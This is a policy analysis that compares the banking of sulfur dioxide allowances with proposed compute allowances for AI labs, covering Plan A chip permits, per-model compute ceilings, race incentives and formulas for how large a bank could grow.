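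The post finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it, while a FLOP in frontier research may be far more dangerous than one at a startup. This is a good objection to a single market for all computing, but it is weaker against Christoph's version, because only high-stakes training runs would need permits and riskier developers would need more of them.

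### Permits to build chips

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The research group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls the scenario's policy program Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under Plan A, countries cap their production of robots and AI chips. Governments auction permits to build them, and companies can trade the permits freely, according to a passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). The auction revenue pays for a dividend to citizens.

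*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan as allowing production to grow fourfold each year and capping the US in 2032 at 80 million robots and chips equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 processors. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year. They may mean growth of the whole economy, so the review's direct quotation is the safer source for the cap on chips.

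These permits cover building a chip, which the owner can then use until it wears out. A lab that leaves a chip idle in 2032 can't make it do two years' work in 2033. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether a company could save an unused permit and build the chip later.

The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because China and the United States have no obvious way to divide it. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on current numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A also considers cap-and-trade for consumer chips, but only if production seems likely to reach about twice today's level. The alternative is to redesign the chips so that nobody can train AI on them.

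### Ceilings on a single model

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a proposal from 2023, would limit the compute used to train each model, starting from 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2022. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the limit would rise by 58 percent a year.

| Year | Most compute for one model (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2037 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

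OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, over four times the 2026 limit. Under the target, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs, which Bornstein and Bedi say the largest runs are approaching, would be about 160 times the 2026 limit.

A developer can't get around the ceiling by training in stages, because all of an earlier model's compute counts toward any model built on it. If someone finds a way to get the same performance from half the compute, every FLOP used with that method counts double.

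Under this rule, a lab can't carry unused room below the ceiling into later years. The ceiling rises 58 percent in 2027 whether a lab trains only small models in 2026 or trains up to the ceiling. The rule also doesn't limit how many models a lab trains, so total compute could grow much faster than 58 percent a year.

Special hardware could help enforce such ceilings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let countries prove to each other how much compute went into a model, or that nobody had used a set of chips to train a model above an agreed size.

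### Shares of a company's compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for an international deal. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave 5 percent for making its models more capable.

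A lab that gives customers 80 percent this year can't offset that by giving them 60 percent next year. But the post doesn't say over what period auditors would measure the shares. With a yearly average, a lab could give customers 100 percent for six months and 40 percent for the next six, and still report 70 percent. This would let it bank research time within the year, which a monthly check would prevent.

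A share also doesn't limit the amount of research compute. If a company's total compute quadruples, so does the 5 percent.

The simplest version of the plan requires companies to use all their compute for customers, which amounts to a pause in developing better models. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might "frontload data generation for later usage". A lab that expected a pause could use its models to produce large amounts of training data beforehand, store it, and train on it once the pause ended. Companies could therefore do some of their computing early even under a rule with no allowances to save.

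The same post raises a related worry that, during a long international agreement, countries could accumulate a great deal of compute that nobody is using to improve AI, and all of it would become available at once if the agreement collapsed. A country would not need saved permits to use these chips.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a more flexible arrangement in which a regulator limits the total services that customers lose to safety research over the whole period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. In the main example, that period lasts 18 months at full speed, and customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received, or about two months of average service. The lab can take more compute from customers in some months and less in others, so the budget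 in effect allows both banking and borrowing.

Gan finds that it is usually best to take compute for safety research early. What researchers learn early reduces danger for the rest of the period, and customers lose more by giving up compute later, when models are better. In the model, using the budget this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, or from an assumed 25 percent to 14 percent. Gan treats these results as a scenario, not a forecast.

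Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to make superintelligent AI safe. Because the pledge set a fixed amount with flexible timing, using less in the early years would have left more for the later ones.

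## What does the sulfur bank imply for compute allowances?

AI companies would probably save compute allowances if they expected the allowances to become much more valuable, as utilities did with sulfur dioxide allowances. The sulfur program is a weaker guide to what would happen when AI companies used their saved allowances, because utilities weren't racing each other and a ton of sulfur dioxide did about as much harm in 2003 as in 1996. If compute becomes more dangerous as AI improves, saving allowances for later could increase the harm.

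No company has held a compute allowance, so any statement about how AI companies would use one is an inference. Suppose a regulator issues allowances that each cover a fixed number of FLOPs, and companies can save them without limit, as the Acid Rain Program allowed.

### Would saving pay?

A company has a financial reason to save an allowance only if it expects the allowance's value to rise faster than the company's discount rate. The same rule applies to compute allowances because it holds for any asset that can be stored at no cost.

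Sulfur allowances met this condition because the cap tightened in 2000. Several compute proposals would instead let the limit grow every year, so the price of an allowance would rise only if demand for compute grew faster still. Ignoring the cost of chips and electricity, a simple version is

price next year ÷ price this year = (demand growth ÷ budget growth)^(1/ε)

Both growth rates are yearly multiples. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which companies cut their use of compute when its price rises by 1 percent.

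*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a limit that grows by 58 percent a year, and estimates that training compute actually grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. The limit applies to single models, but if a total budget and total demand grew at these rates, demand would double every year relative to the budget. The allowance price would also double every year if ε is 1, and would rise by 41 percent a year if ε is 2. Either increase would make saving allowances very attractive. If demand grew by only 50 percent a year, the price would fall and companies would have no reason to save.

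Cheaper computing would also encourage saving. In Bornstein and Bedi's one-year model, rearranging the formula gives the allowance price when total computing is fixed at x:

b = k ÷ x^(k+1) − a

With k at 1, x at 7.07 and the running cost a at 0.01, the allowance price is also 0.01. If the running cost halves, companies want to compute more but the cap stops them, and the price rises by half, to 0.015. If nothing changes, the price stays flat and nobody saves allowances. Bornstein and Bedi don't use their model this way, and the total in their plan is not fixed.

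AI companies would probably have a higher discount rate than the roughly 4 percent that fits the sulfur bank. Ellerman and Montero advise caution in applying their low rate to other permits, but they also warn against assuming a high one.

Sulfur allowance prices hardly moved with the stock market, but compute allowance prices would presumably rise and fall with expected profits from AI, and so with the share prices of large technology companies. If a compute allowance had a beta of 1.5 and investors expected stocks to return five percentage points more than Treasury notes, the discount rate would be about 11 percent. Saving allowances would still be profitable if their price rose by 41 percent a year.

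### A race to be first

A utility that kept an allowance from 1998 until 2003 gave up only the return on the money tied up in it. An AI company that delays a training run could also fall behind its rivals. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes how better models bring in revenue, investment and talented researchers, which help a lab build the next model.

Suppose a company's discount rate is 10 percent, and each year there is some chance that a rival wins the AI race and makes the company's saved allowances worthless. That chance raises the return the company needs from saving above 10 percent.

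| Yearly chance that savings become worthless | Price rise needed for saving to pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 45% | 100% |

Even if the allowance price doubled every year, a company that saw more than a 45 percent chance of losing would use its allowances now. The table overstates the pressure to use them early if losing companies could still sell their allowances for a good price.

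In an AI race, a rival's use of its banked compute allowances would also be a reason to use one's own sooner. Utilities in the sulfur market had reason to wait when others used up their banked allowances, because the remaining ones became scarcer and more valuable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a similar danger in an international agreement, where a country that fears another will secretly race ahead is tempted to do so first.

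Buying too many chips would probably shrink a compute bank, even though building too many scrubbers could enlarge the sulfur bank. A utility with a scrubber kept cutting emissions because the scrubber was cheap to run, which left it more allowances to bank. An AI company that has bought chips saves little by leaving them idle, because it has already paid much of the cost of computing, and the chips lose value as better ones appear.

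### What would show whether saving or spending prevails

The clearest evidence would be how many allowances AI companies left unused in the first year. Utilities saved 39 percent of the sulfur dioxide allowances issued for 1995. If AI companies used nearly all of theirs despite expecting a much greater shortage later, the AI race would be the likely reason.

Auction prices would also help if the regulator sold later vintages alongside current ones, as EPA does. A deep discount on the later vintages would suggest that companies badly want compute now, but it could also mean that buyers fear a rule change.

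Futures markets for compute would be a weaker guide. Gupta's *AI compute has a governance problem* reports that three regulated derivatives exchanges have announced competing products. The prices of these products would reflect the cost of computing capacity, which may fall as chips improve even while allowances become more valuable.

felipecalerof describes the AI industry as already short of compute, which might seem to show that companies would use every allowance. But a company without enough chips can't use all its allowances, however much it wants to. The test has to come from a cap low enough to restrict what companies do with the chips they have.

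### How large could the bank become?

Utilities saved about 30 percent of their allowances over five years. That figure is a starting point for estimating what share of compute allowances AI companies would save, though their share might be very different.

With a flat budget of 100 units a year, companies would receive 500 units in five years and save 150, or 1.5 years of allowances.

If the budget grew by 58 percent a year, companies would receive 100, 158, 251, 398 and 631 units, or about 1,540 in all. They would save 30 percent, or about 462 units. The sixth year's budget would be 1,000 units, so the bank would equal 46 percent of that year's allowances.

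The sulfur bank held 11.65 million allowances, or 1.24 years' worth at the average Phase II cap of 9.39 million a year. This is less than 1.5 years' worth because the annual cap rose when more plants joined the program.

In general, if companies save a share s of every year's allowances for n years and the budget grows by a factor of g each year,

bank ÷ next year's budget = s × (1 − g^(−n)) ÷ (g − 1)

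| Budget growth | Bank after five years, in years of the next budget | Upper limit if companies kept saving 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | No limit |
| 58% a year | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Doubling every year | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Fourfold every year | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the flat budget, the formula reduces to s × n. The last two growth rates come from different accounts of Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox describe one doubling a year, while the fourfold figure applies to the production of chips and robots.

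A fast-growing budget therefore keeps the bank small relative to each year's budget. If the budget grew 58 percent a year and companies used the whole bank in the sixth year, they would do 1.46 times as much computing as that year's budget. The budget would reach that level about ten months later anyway. Under a flat budget, they could do 2.5 times as much computing as that year's budget, a level the budget alone would never reach.

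These figures are for the whole industry. A company that received a fifth of the sixth year's allowances and bought every other company's saved allowances could do 3.3 times its usual computing under the 58 percent budget, or 8.5 times under a flat one. Who held the banked sulfur allowances mattered much less, because there were well over a hundred utilities and none could get far ahead of the others by burning more high-sulfur coal.

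### Could anyone predict the size in advance?

Forecasting errors had little effect on the ideal size of the sulfur bank because of the mix of plants in Phase I. A compute program that covered the same companies throughout would lack this protection.

Forecasting errors could also be much larger than the 20 percent that Ellerman and Montero tested. If a forecaster expected training compute to grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and it grew by 0.5, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 32 after five years.

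Another finding is more likely to hold. Companies that can save allowances and expect a stricter cap later can be expected to cut emissions early, even when the first cap is too loose to require it. A regulator could therefore start with an easy compute budget, announce a tighter one, and still see some early restraint. This would depend on companies believing the announcement and not being in too much of a hurry.

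### Saving without holding back

Cheap western coal let some utilities save allowances without special effort. AI companies could do the same by becoming more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30.

Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the program. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to reduce electricity use, and a more efficient company does use less. Similarly, a plant that switched to western coal to save money still emitted less sulfur dioxide.

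The comparison with sulfur fails if the purpose is to slow AI progress. Suppose a lab finds an algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the FLOPs. It could save half of its training allowances while progressing as fast as before, so its bank would reflect greater efficiency rather than restraint. It could later use those allowances with the better algorithm and progress even faster.

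A regulator could adjust saved allowances to account for better algorithms, as *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* does with FLOPs, but someone would have to measure each improvement and decide which ones count.

Starting allocations could also be too generous. Christoph points out that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47 percent. A compute program could recover from a loose start the same way, but companies allowed to save allowances from the loose years could use them to delay the effect of a tighter budget.

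The choice of baseline is harder for AI. Sulfur dioxide emissions fell after the baseline years, so many plants received generous allocations. Compute use has been growing quickly, so an old baseline would leave AI companies with far too little. If a company's use grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, an allocation that matched its use three years earlier would cover only about 3 percent of what it now needs.

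Companies would therefore argue for a recent baseline. But if they knew a future year would count, they could do extra computing that year to get a larger allocation. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* fixes its starting point at January 1, 2022, so that nobody gains by delaying negotiations. A commenter replied that companies without a model like GPT-4 would be less likely to accept the plan, because they would have to stay behind OpenAI until 2029.

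Banking would also make cheating more rewarding. felipecalerof worries that a lab could disguise research as customer service to avoid a cap on research compute. Without banking, the lab would gain from this only in years when it would otherwise exceed the cap, but with banking it would gain every year, because each hidden FLOP leaves an allowance to use later. EPA could measure sulfur dioxide with instruments in the smokestack. Christoph notes that cloud providers already track chip use by the hour, but counting chip-hours doesn't show what the computing was for.

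### If companies expected their savings to lose value

AI companies that expected a rule change to cancel their saved allowances would have good reason to use them first. The sulfur record is a poor test of this, because too many other things were pushing emissions down when allowances lost their value.

The incentive to rush would probably be stronger for AI, because a lab that trained a model before a deadline could keep using it for years, whereas a utility that burned extra high-sulfur coal got cheaper electricity for a few months. A rush would be worst when AI had started to look dangerous, which is also when governments would be most likely to tighten the rules.

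Labs could act quickly by reassigning chips that serve customers. The AI Futures Project suggests shares under which only 5 percent of a company's compute would go to making its models more capable. If the rules changed to let the company use all its chips for this, and it was willing to lose its customers for a while, it could put 20 times as much compute into that work.

Promising to honor saved allowances would remove companies' reason to rush to use them, but it would also weaken an emergency cut. If companies had saved 1.5 years' worth of allowances and the government halved a flat budget, they could keep computing at the old level for three years by using half a year's worth of savings annually. If they had saved only 0.46 years' worth and the government halved the sixth year's budget and froze it there, they could keep computing at the old sixth-year level for about 11 months.

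felipecalerof wants regulators to adjust caps as evidence about AI comes in. The more freely they can do this, the less a company can count on a saved allowance, so it would be hard to combine flexible caps with a large bank. One compromise is to trim savings under a rule announced in advance, as EPA does in its newer nitrogen oxides program. Companies would then have less reason to rush when the government tightened the cap.

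A compute limit could also disappear. AI Impacts suggests that the law could expire, a breakthrough by a rival country could alarm the government into repealing it, or a court could strike it down. It also asks how often similar policies end suddenly. The 2008 ruling against EPA's tighter sulfur cap is one example. Scrubbers kept cutting emissions after that ruling, but AI companies would have no equivalent equipment to hold compute down, and their spare chips would be ready to use.

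### Using more later

Delaying sulfur dioxide emissions by five or six years did no extra harm as long as a ton was about equally harmful in any year.

Several writers on AI think the timing matters much more for compute. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow AI development late in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, because the risks would be greater by then and the AI systems would be better at helping with safety research. AI Impacts also considers time near the end more valuable, because researchers would have a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like.

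felipecalerof calls the period when preparation does the most good a "critical window". A short pause before this window adds no time within it. It can even shorten the window if companies catch up quickly using the chips and algorithms that appeared during the pause.

On this view, banking restrains computing at the wrong time, because companies would hold back in the early years and then do extra computing when AI was more capable. If the danger from a FLOP doubled every year, for example, a FLOP used five years later would be 32 times as dangerous.

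There are also reasons to value early restraint. It would give regulators experience before the most dangerous period, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that more time with less capable models might be better if labs can't stop rivals from stealing or copying their work. Members of the group disagree about whether strong limits would already be useful today. The argument against banking is therefore much weaker for people who worry about today's systems than for those who think nearly all the danger comes late.

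### Saved permits and stored-up chips

Forethought, a research organization, uses the term "dry tinder" for the chips that would accumulate during a long agreement. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while countries hold back software improvements. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

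Applying the same estimate to saved allowances gives a rough idea of how much they would matter:

| What companies could suddenly use | Increase in compute | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings under a budget growing 58% a year | 1.46 times | 9 months |
| Savings under a flat budget | 2.5 times | 6 months |
| Chips built under Plan A by 2033 | About 100 times | 2 weeks |
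| Chips built under Plan A by 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The first two rows extend Forethought's argument and assume that companies use all their saved allowances within a year. The estimate behind the table is also very uncertain. But the differences are so large that a sensible amount of banking looks like a much smaller problem than the stockpile of chips.

The effect of banking also depends on what a permit covers. A company that saves a permit to use compute may already own a chip it could switch on at once, but a saved permit to build a chip means that the chip doesn't exist yet, so banking these permits would reduce the stockpile of chips for a while. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that selling permits before companies build anything makes them harder to evade, especially if governments monitor the industrial zones closely.

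A badly designed pause can also be worse than no pause. According to the LessWrong post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a pause that fails to reduce the risk may leave more compute in the world and use up the political will for another attempt. The post still describes a simple slowdown as probably better than nothing.

### Would hardware keep the spending gradual?

A company can use its saved compute allowances only if it has enough chips. If its chips can do only 10 percent more computing than its annual budget allows, it can use savings worth at most a tenth of a year's budget each year. Under a flat budget, using up savings worth 1.5 years of budget would take 15 years.

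Other obstacles could slow companies down. AI Impacts questions whether a lab could jump straight to a much larger training run, since labs learn from each smaller one. AI Impacts expects the result of a pause to fall somewhere between catching up completely and resuming at the old pace. felipecalerof adds that several years of limits would reduce demand for chips, so the industry would develop better ones more slowly.

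But a cap restricts companies only if they have enough chips to exceed it. If chips are too scarce for companies to use up their allowances, the cap has little effect and a saved allowance is worth almost nothing. The hardware limit is therefore weakest when the cap restricts companies most. It is weaker still for a cap on research or training alone, because a company can switch chips to that work from serving customers.

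The need for chips would protect best against a sudden surge in the use of banked allowances if the cap covered all computing. Companies would then have little reason to buy many more chips than they could use under the cap, so they would have to order more before using a large bank of allowances. Regulators could see those orders before the surge began.

Utilities used the sulfur bank slowly for reasons that had little to do with hardware, which makes their behavior useful evidence for compute allowances. They had enough allowances to stop cutting emissions in 2000, but because of the prospect of higher costs later, each year they used saved allowances equal to only 7 to 12 percent of that year's new ones.

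AI companies could also be slow to use banked compute allowances if they expected the program to last and had no great advantage in being first. Limited hardware would slow them further. In a close race, however, they would have much less of the reason utilities had for waiting, so the sulfur record is poor evidence that AI companies would wait.

A regulator that didn't want to rely on companies to be patient could limit how many saved allowances they could use each year. A limit of 10 percent of the current year's budget would be close to the pace that utilities chose. If the budget grew by 58 percent a year, companies would need nearly three years to use savings equal to 46 percent of the budget in the first of those years. They would probably also save less, because they couldn't count on using an allowance when they wanted it most.
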